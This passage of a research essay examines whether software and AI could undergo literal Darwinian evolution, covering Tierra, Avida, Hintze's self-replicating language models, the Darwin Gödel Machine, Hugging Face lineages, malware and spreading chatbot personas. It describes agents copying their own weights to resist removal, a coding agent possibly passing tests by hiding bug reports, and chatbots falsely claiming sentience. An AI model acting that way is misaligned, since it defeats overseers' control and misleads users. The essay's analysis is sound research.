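Mitochondria are at least secure, since most complex cells can't live without them. People would be that secure only while machines had no substitute for them. Rainey observes that the dependence starts out lopsided, because AI devices depend completely on people, who don't fully depend on the devices. This could reverse if people forgot how to manage without AI and automated industry became able to run without people, and the partnership would then no longer protect us.

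Dependence is also weak evidence that two things are becoming one. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a reply to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) points out that navigation software can become indispensable while remaining an external aid. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration, from ordinary tool use to a shared system of memory and thought, and concludes that nobody has established the highest level. Shi is asking whether a person and an AI form a single mind, which could happen without the two reproducing as a unit, and vice versa. But the example applies to both questions, because a driver's dependence on navigation software doesn't cause the driver's children to inherit it.

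Even a perfect partnership between people and AI might not help the rest of nature. People and cattle depend on each other, and together they have taken over land that wild animals used to occupy. People and AI could do the same on a larger scale.

### Lovelock's argument for keeping the living world

Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, argued in his book *Novacene* (2019) that machines would have a reason to preserve nature. He expected AI to give rise to self-sufficient electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh. In an extract, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Lovelock, 2020), he wrote that they would need people and "the whole organic world" to keep the planet cool, at least initially, and so would have no reason to start a war with us.

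Another extract, Lovelock's *Gaia's Fever*, explains why cooling matters. The Sun gets hotter with age. Living things have counteracted this by removing carbon dioxide from the air, and plankton shells have locked some of it into chalk and limestone. If a disaster such as an asteroid strike stopped that removal, the Earth could warm until seawater evaporated and the water vapour, a greenhouse gas, caused more warming. Lovelock thought that if the average temperature passed 47 °C, the Earth would go on to become too hot even for silicon-based minds to survive. The average when he wrote was about 15 °C, and he considered reaching 47 °C very unlikely in the imaginable future.

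Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* describes Daisyworld, Lovelock's model of how life can regulate temperature on a simulated planet with black and white daisies. When the planet warms, white daisies spread and reflect more sunlight, which cools it. When it gets too cold, black daisies spread and absorb more. The simulation shows that regulation can arise without anyone planning it, but not that the regulator has to be alive, since a white plastic sheet would reflect sunlight as well as a white daisy.

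The main objection to Lovelock's argument is that machines clever enough to outthink us could probably cool the Earth without preserving life. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* reports that he expected them to use other kinds of geoengineering as well as preserving life. The Sun brightens by roughly 1% every hundred million years, so a shade in space that blocked 1% of sunlight would offset about a hundred million years of brightening. It would have to cover about 1.3 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of France. That is a huge project, but it's not obviously beyond a civilisation that could mine asteroids. The shade wouldn't remove carbon dioxide, so the machines would also need a chemical way to do that, or a larger shade.

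They could also leave for space, as Moravec expected, where Earth's climate wouldn't matter to them. Those that stayed might not worry about the distant future either. Lovelock said in the Discover interview *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future* that cyborgs would think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and that the time before the Sun overheats the Earth would seem like an eternity to them.

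By Lovelock's argument, machines would also need less of nature than he suggests. Cooling the planet requires plankton, forests and soil, but not elephants, and it's hard to see why it would require people, who currently warm the planet by burning fuel. Lovelock didn't expect the arrangement to last either. UnHerd quotes his view that "organic Gaia will probably die" eventually, with an electronic ecosystem in its place. His position is best read as an argument that machines will displace living things slowly and peacefully, and it makes living things useful only until machines have a better way to control the climate.

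### Observations that would favour dependence

Researchers could test Rainey's version. They could check whether the AI systems of parents and their adult children resemble each other more than those of unrelated people with similar incomes, languages and jobs. They could then ask whether differences between the systems help to explain how many children people have. The most informative test would be to repeal the law or custom that made families pass on their AI. If people and their AI still reproduced together for several generations, the partnership would no longer depend on that law or custom.

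None of this would show that machines can't do without us. Testing that would mean measuring how much human work and living nature an automated industry needs for each unit of output. Both amounts should keep falling towards zero as the machines improve if displacement is coming. If dependence is lasting, at least one should level off, and machines cut off from people or ecosystems should break down or stop multiplying even when they have had time and money to find substitutes. The evidence would be stronger still if automated companies paid to protect forests or plankton where no law required it, because losing them hurt production.

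## Evolution in experiments with self-copying programs

Boudry disagrees with Müller's group about how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution, but neither doubts that computer programs can evolve. Researchers have observed programs evolving since about 1990. How far such evolution can go is much less certain, because most of the experiments eventually stopped producing anything new.

### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray, then at the University of Delaware, built Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), the best-known early system. Ray (1995) wrote in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that he wanted to synthesise life rather than simulate it. He hoped for a burst of diversity like the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major animal groups appeared.

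An organism in Tierra is a short program in the memory of a simulated computer. Ray wrote the first one, the 80-instruction ancestor, by hand. He explains that 48 of its instructions do nothing when they run, but serve in groups of four as labels that help the program find its beginning and end. Once the program has measured itself, it reserves a block of memory for a daughter, copies itself into the block and divides. The daughter then starts copying itself too. When memory fills up, Tierra deletes old programs and ones that make many errors. Mutations come from random changes in memory and from mistakes in copying.

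The labels help make these programs evolvable because a jump to a matching label still works after an instruction is inserted earlier in the program. A jump to a fixed position, such as position 57, would then land in the wrong place.

Tierra doesn't score its programs, so the ones that copy themselves fastest become common. Shorter programs soon appeared. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Much larger programs also appeared, including one of more than 23,000 instructions.

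Other programs evolved into parasites. A typical parasite had 45 instructions and no copying routine, so it ran the routine in a neighbour's code. Because it was shorter than its host, it could reproduce faster, but only while hosts were common. When Ray turned mutation off and let hosts and parasites compete, their numbers rose and fell in the cycles that Lotka and Volterra had described for predators and prey.

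Some hosts then became immune. According to Ars Electronica, they stopped storing their size and location and instead measured themselves before every copy. A parasite running this code lost its own program's location. The extra measuring took the host time, and parasites that also remeasured themselves could get round the defence. Hyper-parasites appeared next. They let a parasite run their code, then used its processor time to copy themselves. In the uniform populations that followed, Ray found programs that could reproduce only in cooperating groups, and then cheats that invaded the groups.

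Nobody wrote the parasites or programmed any cheating, which supports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's prediction that cheating will appear when nobody controls selection. But the parasites could exist only because Ray had allowed programs to run one another's code. So how well the prediction applies to AI agents depends partly on what the agents can do to one another.

### Avida

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown designed Avida in 1993, using Tierra as their model. As in Tierra, the organisms are programs that reserve memory, copy themselves into it and divide, and mutations include copying errors. The main difference is that Avida gives extra processor time to programs that perform particular calculations. A program can therefore succeed by performing these calculations as well as by copying itself quickly.

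Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used this feature in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how complex abilities evolve. The hardest function they rewarded checks whether two numbers match at each binary digit. It needs many instructions working together, so it is very unlikely to arise all at once. In a language with 26 instructions, for example, a particular sequence of ten would turn up by chance about once in 141 trillion tries.

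Populations of self-copying programs often evolved complex functions by building on simpler ones that had evolved earlier. The first programs able to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations. No particular intermediate step was essential, so there were several routes to the same function. But complex functions evolved only when the simpler functions were also rewarded.

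Avida meets the conditions that Yudkowsky set for complex adaptation. Its selection is neither fully controlled nor fully uncontrolled. The researchers decided which functions earned extra time, but didn't write the solutions or choose which individual programs to copy.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray and the designers of Avida began with a program that could already copy itself. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) credits the mathematician Nils Barricelli with originating a different approach, in which self-copying structures emerged from simple interacting elements. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that the computer scientist John Koza found self-copying programs by random search.

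In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. In every round, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, then separated the halves. A program could overwrite itself or its partner, but nothing rewarded it for doing so. In about 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

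The researchers thought that interaction between programs was the main cause of the takeovers. Takeovers happened about as often when they switched random mutation off. In a separate set of runs of only 128 rounds, takeovers happened in just 3 of 1,000 runs, so the starting programs rarely included a successful replicator.

Some of the same researchers later revised this explanation. In 2024 they could detect replicators only after these had spread, but in *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that could recognise a single one. The interacting soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, compared with about 29 million for completely random programs and only 450,000 for random programs in which roughly half of each consisted of working instructions. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way of finding replicators, although a replicator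 needs other programs to overwrite in order to spread.

The choice of language also matters a great deal. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest replicator they could write in it was 60 bytes long, and a modified version of the language needed 25. Neither language produced a replicator by itself, even after billions of runs. Any particular sequence of 25 bytes has about one chance in 10⁶⁰ of turning up at random. Yet when the researchers added a replicator they had written, it often took over. Replicators can therefore spread well in a system where they are very unlikely to arise. In an engineered system, the first replicator doesn't have to arise by chance, because somebody can write it.

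### Why the novelty runs out

Ray's programs never produced anything like the Cambrian explosion, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting". Computer scientists are still pursuing open-endedness, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes as an attempt to reproduce the unbounded novelty of biological evolution.

Tierra gave programs few ways to succeed. Getting shorter worked very well at first, but a program that has shrunk from 80 instructions to 22 can't shrink much more and still copy itself. Avida offers more ways to succeed, but it rewards only a finite list of functions. Once a population performs them all, it can improve mainly in efficiency.

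The programs can't change the basic rules either. A program in Tierra can't invent a new instruction or build a new kind of computer, whereas a forest creates new opportunities for birds, insects and fungi. *Evolving Symbiosis* similarly notes that a fixed interpreter runs the programs in the 2024 soup, while Barricelli's structures depended partly on how one defined the rules of interaction.

Unchanging surroundings also make variation less useful. Kruijssen (2026) proves in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* that random changes to a model already fitted to a fixed problem can't be expected to improve it. Kruijssen then simulated problems that changed unpredictably. About 80% of the time, the best model after a change came from a group that had been deliberately altered at random. In Tierra, parasites provided this kind of change for their hosts. But an arms race can also repeat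 itself, with one defence replacing another and neither side becoming more complex.

These explanations concern small, closed worlds. AI agents with access to the internet would have far richer surroundings, including other agents and people trying to stop them. So although the experiments show that variation and selection aren't enough to keep producing novelty, they don't show that evolving software must run out of it.

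### Language models as organisms

In all these systems, the organism is an ordinary computer program, and usually a short one. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asked whether a language model could be the organism instead. Arend Hintze, who studies digital evolution at Dalarna University in Sweden, compared five ways in which a model might reproduce:

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Outcome |
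|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | All the weights | None | Copies itself but can't evolve |
| Train a new model from a written genome | The genome | Mistakes in reciting the genome | Selection improves copying |
| Copy the weights and alter them | The altered weights | Random changes to the weights | Dies out, stops mutating or stalls |
| Teach a new model | The genome and some knowledge | Mistakes in reciting the genome | Passes on the genome well but loses knowledge |
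| Copy the weights, then train further | The weights and a set of texts | Changes to the texts | Hintze didn't test it |

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Computers copy files exactly, so copies of a weight file have no heritable differences for selection to act on. Selection could still favour one existing model over another, but evolution could not continue once one model had replaced the others.

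To get variation, Hintze used what he calls a genome, a text that the model recites in response to a fixed prompt. The genome has two uses, like the description in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. It is a program for building and training a new model, and it is the text that the new model learns to recite. Models choose each character partly by chance, so they sometimes make mistakes, which are the mutations. Hintze ran the experiments in a sealed environment without network access.

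His first model had about 1.2 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. He followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring genomes from each. The number of exact copies was 14, then 15, then 14. All the other genomes had lethal mutations, because the genome was almost entirely computer code and nearly any change broke it. In one case, a mutation misspelled the name of the file that the environment needed to find.

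Hintze then added text that the computer ignores when it runs the code. In one offspring, the word "ever" in this text became "evs.", and all 20 of its own offspring carried the same mistake. So mutations that don't kill a model can be inherited.

To see whether selection could improve a model, he started with a poor copier. It had about 27,000 parameters, and only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included extra lines that adjusted the size and training of the next model, and a mutation in one of these lines couldn't break the program. He gave each of 100 such models the same amount of computing, so that models that needed less computing per copy and copied more accurately could leave more working offspring.

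After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement. One made the network slightly wider and the other made it learn faster, and each did so by disabling two of the extra lines. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, without checking that their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

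### What adapted and what drifted

Only copying improved in these populations. Hintze next followed three single lineages whose genomes also carried something else. At each step, he compared several offspring and continued with the fittest.

One genome carried an abridged short story about a chess-playing machine that kills its inventor. Selection favoured accurate copying that used little computation, and the number of arithmetic operations needed to make a copy fell from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. The story affected fitness only through its length, because a shorter story took less computation to copy. It lost its title and many of its words, and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282.

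Another genome carried 100 questions with their answers. The ancestor could recall every answer, but doing so brought no advantage. After 300 steps, mutations had damaged 26 of the lines, and the model could answer only 84 of the questions.

The third carried instructions for a simple game in which a player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. This time, fitness depended on the score. The first player handled 47.5% of the blocks correctly. The lineage produced a perfect player after 107 steps, which took about an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

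This is clear evidence of adaptation, but the experiment's design helped a great deal. Hintze designed the system to vary the 64 letters that controlled the player while leaving the rest of the genome mostly unchanged. An ordinary program that mutated the same letters, without a language model, improved about as quickly. The language model added a new way of reproducing but did not improve the search. Selection also depended only on the score, so one early mutation survived even though it doubled the resources needed to make a copy.

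### How selection can switch mutation off

The rise from 5.5% to 92% exact copies also left much less variation for selection to act on later. Hintze saw the same process reduce variation to zero when he treated the weights as the genome. In that setup, the parent's program copied its weights, changed a few at random and saved the result.

He started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and ran them for up to 5,000 generations. The models carried a player for the same game that initially handled half the blocks correctly. Average scores among the working models rose only to between 57% and 60%. Harmful mutations built up, especially at higher mutation rates, and 75 of the 100 populations at the highest rate died out.

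Another 12 populations at that rate stopped changing altogether. Nearly all their working models had the same two-character alteration in the program, which made the computer ignore the part of the instruction that changed the weights. From then on, every copy was exact. The alteration arose independently in all 12 populations.

Mutation disappeared because it reduced the number of working offspring. In Hintze's first language model, only 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and all the mutants were lethal. A perfect copier would leave about 1.4 times as many working offspring. By the formula used for Yudkowsky's argument, it would grow from 1% to 99% of the population in about 28 generations. A useful mutation might eventually have given a larger advantage than perfect copying, but the perfect copiers would probably take over first.

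Selection lowers mutation rates in living things too, but Hintze notes that chance and the burden of greater accuracy keep them above zero, whereas software has no such lower limit. To keep populations changing, he gave exact copies a fitness of zero, but all 80 of the new populations died out. His search of possible designs was small, and he leaves open whether a better one could keep both variation and reliable copying.

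### The cost for a real model

Tiny models that have learned only their genome are very different from the systems that worry Hendrycks, so Hintze also tried Qwen3-0.6B, an openly published language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, which took on the order of 10²³ arithmetic operations. Hintze instead trained a new model of the same design on text that Qwen3-0.6B generated.

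After training on 2 billion tokens, the offspring could pass on the genome well. Of 16 further genomes it produced, 13 worked and 11 were exact copies. But it had learned much less of everything else. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with 79 for its parent. On seven standard tests, it recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. For example, if the parent scored 55% on a test where guessing gives 25%, the offspring would score about 35%.

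Making this offspring took about three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that one trained on 10 billion tokens would take up to 16 days, and that a hundred of them would take about four and a half years on a single card. He considers evolving a population of good copies infeasible at present.

This is convincing for a hobbyist but less so for a large company. With a hundred cards running at once, a generation would take 16 days. A variant with a 10% advantage needs 96 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population, which would take a little over four years. Loss of knowledge is the more serious obstacle, because each generation would probably lose more. Hintze trained only one grandchild, on far less text, and it had no working offspring.

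Qwen3-0.6B was also too small to write a working genome, so Hintze had to train it to recite one. Five of the nine leading models he prompted wrote one, and the smallest model of any kind to succeed had 27 billion parameters. So the models that can design a replicator are still far larger than the ones Hintze had the resources to copy by teaching.

He thinks copying the weights and then training the copy further would avoid many of these problems, since the offspring would keep what its parent had learned. He would call this "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution. But on Godfrey-Smith's account, variation doesn't have to be random. If offspring inherited their training texts, and differences between the texts affected how many copies each model left, natural selection could still act on those differences.

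### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models can also take part in evolution without reproducing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model writes the mutations and coding agents multiply. Müller and colleagues thought this system was gradually moving towards an ecosystem scenario.

The title of *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the 2025 system relies on tests instead. It keeps an archive of agents rather than just the current best, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants.

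Boudry notes that the tests are SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. People chose both. An agent that became better at finding spare computers to run on would have no more descendants unless it also solved more programming problems. The agents also cannot change how the system maintains its archive or chooses parents. This is controlled selection by the definition used here, even though nobody approves each new agent. Boudry borrows the AI model Claude's comparison of the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to bacteria exposed to an antibiotic.

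Later systems give the software more freedom. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This gives them more control over variation, but people still control selection as long as they set tests that the software can't alter. That control doesn't guarantee the intended result, because an agent might score very well by making a bug report disappear without fixing the bug.

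### Copying and evolving

Researchers have also tested whether AI agents can copy themselves to new locations, and Hintze cites work in which agents copied their own weights. These tests matter for safety because a program that can copy itself may be hard to remove, but they don't test for evolution. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 identical copies and administrators delete 900 of them. If the other 100 survived because they happened to be on neglected computers, their own copies will be no better at surviving. Evolution would begin only if the survivors survived because of differences that they passed on to their own copies.

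To test how far such evolution could go, researchers could give a population of small models limited computing power on isolated machines. Each model would copy its weights, train the copy on texts the model had inherited and changed, and pass on its own mutation rate. Nobody would score the models, and conditions would change from time to time. In a comparison population, the researchers would choose survivors at random. They would record every parent and offspring to measure both terms of the Price equation.

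If Hintze is right that such evolution limits itself, mutation should fall towards zero and adaptation should stop. Müller and colleagues would expect cheating to appear without anyone asking for it. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, most new abilities would probably come from the models' own redesign, which would show up in the transmission term. If new abilities kept accumulating in the first population but not in the second, long after the researchers had stopped intervening, that would be strong evidence that selection could produce extensive adaptation in designed replicators. The researchers would then need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes to find out whether the result depended on size. They couldn't safely use highly capable models, because a successful experiment might create the kind of system that Müller and colleagues want to prevent.

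## Technologies, firms and AI models as evolving populations

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely record every parent and offspring. They have to use whatever records exist, such as parts catalogues, software archives, factory censuses and posts on Reddit. Copying and death also mean different things in different populations:

| Population | What gets copied | What varies | What counts as death |
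|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | Designs and parts | Engines, bodies, names | The maker stops production |
| Software packages | Code, carried into the next release | Features and links to other packages | Maintainers drop the package |
| Firms | Routines | Ways of working | The firm closes or gives up the routine |
| Published AI models | Weights | Training data, task, licence | Nobody uses the model or builds on it |
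| Malware | The whole program | Ways of spreading and hiding | Defenders remove it or close the hole it uses |
| Chatbot personas | Prompts and stored text | Wording and themes | Users stop passing the text on |

All these populations change, and ecological equations describe some of them well. But to show literal selection, researchers have to find a trait that copies inherit and that affects how many copies there will be.

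### Counting births and deaths

Palaeontologists often know only when a species first and last appears in the fossil record, and they have statistical methods for using those dates to estimate how fast species arise and die out. In *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*, Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied one of these methods to 3,575 car and truck models that 172 manufacturers made in the United States between 1896 and 2014. They took the dates from eBay's catalogue of car parts and counted a model's first year of production as its birth and its last as its death.

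Both rates fell about fourfold over the period. By 2014, about 10.3 new models appeared each year for every 100 on sale, and 11.8 disappeared. At those rates, the average model lasts about eight and a half years, and the 135 models on sale that year would fall to about 108 by 2029.

Gjesfjeld and colleagues then compared three possible influences on the rates: economic growth, oil prices, and the number of models already on the market. The number of models fitted the record far better than the other two. Ecologists would expect this in a habitat that is filling up, but economists would also expect fewer launches in a crowded market. The researchers also left out the cost of developing a new car, though they think it made manufacturers less willing to experiment.

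The method is simple because it leaves out heredity. It needs no family tree or list of features, and assumes only that new models come from existing ones. It also treats each name as a lineage, so a car redesigned ten times under the same name counts as one continuing lineage, while an identical car sold under a new name counts as a birth. The study can therefore detect crowding, but not whether any feature spread because it helped cars to sell.

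It did yield a forecast that the number of hybrid and electric models worldwide would grow from 28 in 2014 to about 200 by 2029, if manufacturers kept introducing about 25 models and discontinuing about 12 each year for every 100 on the market. The researchers expected crowding to slow this growth eventually, as it had among petrol cars, but only after three or four decades of rapid diversification. Ordinary economics would also predict a slowdown, though without a ready-made estimate of its strength. However, the data on electric cars weakly favoured constant rates, so the researchers were assuming that electric cars would slow down because petrol cars had.

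Software archives contain more detail, because they record which programs need which others. Fortuna, Bonachela and Levin (2011), in *Evolution of a modular software network*, studied the first ten major releases of Debian, a free operating system that volunteers build from packages of code. A package may depend on another, which the user has to install first, or conflict with another, so that the two can't be on the same computer. Over the ten releases the number of packages grew from 448 to 28,245, the number of dependencies from 539 to 101,521, and the number of conflicts from 28 to 4,755.

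The researchers simulated installing Debian packages on a computer in random order until no more could be added. In the first release, 95.7% of the available packages could be installed together, but in the tenth only 71.1% could. The number installed still rose from about 430 to about 20,000. Debian's dependencies form modules, which are clusters of packages that rely mainly on one another. When the researchers rewired the dependencies to break up these modules, fewer packages could be installed together in almost every release. The modules had kept most conflicts local, and the share of conflicts that fell within a single module rose from 50% to 74%.

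Fortuna and colleagues compare this to food webs, in which modules may stop the loss of one species from spreading. They liken dependencies to predation and conflicts to competitive exclusion. The comparison with predation is weak, because a fox reduces the number of rabbits, while a program that uses a code library leaves the library intact and may attract more volunteers to maintain it. Conflicting packages also don't necessarily exclude each other from the archive, where both can flourish for decades as long as they're installed on different computers.

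*Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network*, a later paper, made a comparison with the networks through which genes regulate one another. It also found modular structure and took it as a sign of robustness. But programmers divide code into modules on purpose, to stop faults from spreading. Finding the same structure in cells and software suggests that it solves a common problem, though it doesn't show that selection produced it in both.

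### Routines and the firms that carry them

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that routines do for firms roughly what genes do for organisms. A routine is an established way of doing something, such as setting prices, training staff or maintaining a machine. In their models, firms keep their routines while profits are good and look for better ones when profits fall. Profitable firms also expand, so a growing share of the industry uses their routines. A routine can spread to a new branch or a rival even if the company itself never reproduces, which is an objection to Yudkowsky's claim that corporations do not evolve.

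Nelson and Winter simulated an economy of such firms and obtained growth figures much like those Robert Solow had explained with a standard model. Their firms followed rules of thumb, while Solow's model treated everyone as making the best available choice. Overall growth figures therefore aren't enough to tell which account is right.

Records of individual factories are more useful. If we treat each plant's share of output as its number of copies, the Price equation divides an industry's productivity growth into selection and transmission. Selection includes the movement of output towards plants that were already better and the closure of poor plants. Transmission is improvement inside a plant. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan made a similar division for American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. Roughly half of the growth came from plants improving at their existing size,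 and another third from plants that both improved and expanded. The replacement of old plants by new ones added about a quarter. The movement of output towards plants that were already more productive made a slightly negative contribution. Change within firms therefore explains most of the growth in this period, although the new plants are hard to classify without knowing where their routines came from.

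The same economists found a very different pattern in American shops during the 1990s, where nearly all the growth in output per worker came from productive new shops replacing less productive ones. Branches of national chains played a large part in this replacement. A chain that opens a branch copies its stock system, layout and training from existing branches. If those routines are why the branch outlasts the independent shop nearby, this is literal selection, even though managers decide what to copy.

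Evolutionary economics also predicts that large differences between competitors will persist, because routines are hard to imitate. In narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, according to the economist Chad Syverson, a plant near the top of the productivity ranking makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. A textbook market in which every firm has the same technology wouldn't produce such a gap. But economists can now explain it without evolution, by the cost of adjusting or by differences in management, so the gap supports Nelson and Winter's theory without ruling out other explanations. The market also rewards profit, not necessarily efficiency, so an inefficient plant with loyal customers may outlive an efficient one without them.

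### What fine-tuned models inherit

AI models have clearer parents than firms do. A developer trains a base model from scratch, and other people fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, so it literally inherits them.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced their family trees. One base model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own. Some other lineages reached nearly 40 generations.

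The researchers compared the models' labels, such as licence, language and task, and their documentation pages, called model cards. Related models resembled one another more than random pairs did, as an evolutionary biologist would expect. But siblings fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than parent and child. Under simple asexual reproduction with random mutation, parent and child should be more alike, because only one round of copying separates them, compared with two for siblings.

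Some arithmetic shows how strong the bias must be. Suppose every fine-tuned model has the same chance *m* of changing a label, independently of its siblings, and every change goes the same way. A parent and child then match with probability 1 − *m*. Two siblings match if both changed or neither did, which has probability

(1 − m)² + m²

Siblings match more often than parents and children only if *m* exceeds one half. Licences changed in about 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs with a recorded licence, so siblings should match 74.5% of the time and parents and children 85%. The observed pattern must therefore come mainly from labels that most offspring change in the same way, or from families in which nearly all offspring have the same change.

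Fine-tuned models tend to list fewer languages than their parents and to drift towards English alone. Their model cards are about half as long, and about 30% contain wording that marks them as automatically generated. Task labels change in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes fit a single ordering of tasks. Licences drift from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Some of the resemblance between related models may come from how they are documented, because people who use the same fine-tuning software get the same automatic text, and siblings can share a tag that names their parent.

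Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. Those pressures may be real, but a label that changes between parent and child belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. A test for selection would compare how many descendants permissively and restrictively licensed models leave, which the family trees make possible. Here evolutionary theory made a prediction about siblings and parents that economics wouldn't have made, and the failure of that prediction showed that people were changing models in a consistent direction.

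The study examined what people write about the models, not the models' weights, so it can't show whether a model's behaviour passes to its descendants. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a first model a persona or belief, then trained each later model on text its predecessor had written, to see whether the tendency would grow. "Mostly idempotent" means that repeating the process adds little to doing it once, so on their account such tendencies usually don't keep growing. Repeated training therefore seems unlikely to produce steadily stranger models unless somebody also selects among them.

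### Malware

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest analogue of feral AI. They copy themselves onto other people's computers without permission, and they can spread quickly. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program of only 376 bytes, doubled its numbers about every 8.5 seconds at first and infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. But its copies were identical, so selection had no variation to act on.

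Malware changes mostly because people rewrite it. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and checked 250 new web addresses a day for instructions. When defenders began registering those addresses first, its creators released a version that chose from 50,000 a day. Lineages also branch when programmers reuse one another's code, as many did after Mirai's creator published the source code for that malware, which took over cameras and home routers, in 2016. The exact human share of all changes is hard to measure, but in well-documented families like these, people wrote practically all the changes that affected how the malware spread.

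Some computer viruses, called polymorphic viruses, automatically encrypt each copy of themselves with a new key, so that no two files look alike to a scanner. This produces enormous variation with almost no heredity, because a copy's key doesn't depend on its parent's. Copies inherit only the part of the program that does the encrypting, which a person wrote. Viruses have also occasionally changed through true copying errors. In the 1990s, Microsoft Word sometimes corrupted viruses written in its macro language while copying them, and antivirus researchers catalogued some of the damaged versions that could still spread.

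Malware undergoes selection, since scanners remove some versions sooner than others and nobody chooses which copies survive. Evolutionary theory predicts that incomplete clean-ups will favour evasive versions. Economics predicts much the same, because criminals have a reason to pay for evasion. The two predictions differ once developers abandon their malware. If uncontrolled evolution produced much of malware's design, abandoned malware should keep getting better at hiding. Conficker was still infecting computers years after its last known version, but its notable improvements had all come from its developers.

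### Personas that spread through users

A less familiar kind of copying began to attract attention in 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) described chatbot users who believed their AI had awakened and posted long messages on its behalf. Many of the AI personas wrote obsessively about spirals, recursion and machine consciousness. Reports surged in April 2025, mostly from users of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

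Users passed on "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", longer files meant to preserve a particular persona or move it to another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and the intended kind of persona appeared about half the time. She later reported in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* that about 30% of cases led to a project such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. About half of the accounts she was following had stopped posting such material since OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025.

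This evidence is weak because it rests on one person's reading of hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, with no random sample or comparison group. People who kept their persona private would mostly be missing. Lopez also found that personas usually appeared without a seed. If so, two personas may resemble each other because the same model produced both. The decline after GPT-4o's retirement fits this explanation at least as well as it fits contagion. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to trace individual seeds and check whether a persona resembles its own seed more closely than it resembles personas that arose spontaneously.

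*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses firmer records, 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. The logs don't show a persona spreading from one user's chats to another's.

*Persona Parasitology* explores what would follow if these patterns really were parasites. It argues that the pattern of text is what gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona might therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it harmed people. Patterns that depend on a long relationship with one user should become relatively mild, because they need the user to keep functioning. Patterns that spread through posts, or through the training data of later models, could do more harm and still spread. If this is right, different routes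 of transmission should produce distinct strains by late 2026. If the personas all still look alike by then, that would be evidence against strong selection.

Most talk of "viral" ideas offers no predictions like these. But text patterns can mix freely, and companies replace the models these patterns run on within months, so separate strains may never form. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* adds that predicting how a text will spread requires studying why people choose to pass it on. Marketing researchers study the same choices without a theory of parasites.

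Experiments give better evidence that the copying itself is possible. In the *Persona self replication experiment*, researchers had an "awakened" persona from an online community direct its own transfer to GPT-4o and to Llama, a model from another company. They report that the original had trouble telling the copies from itself.

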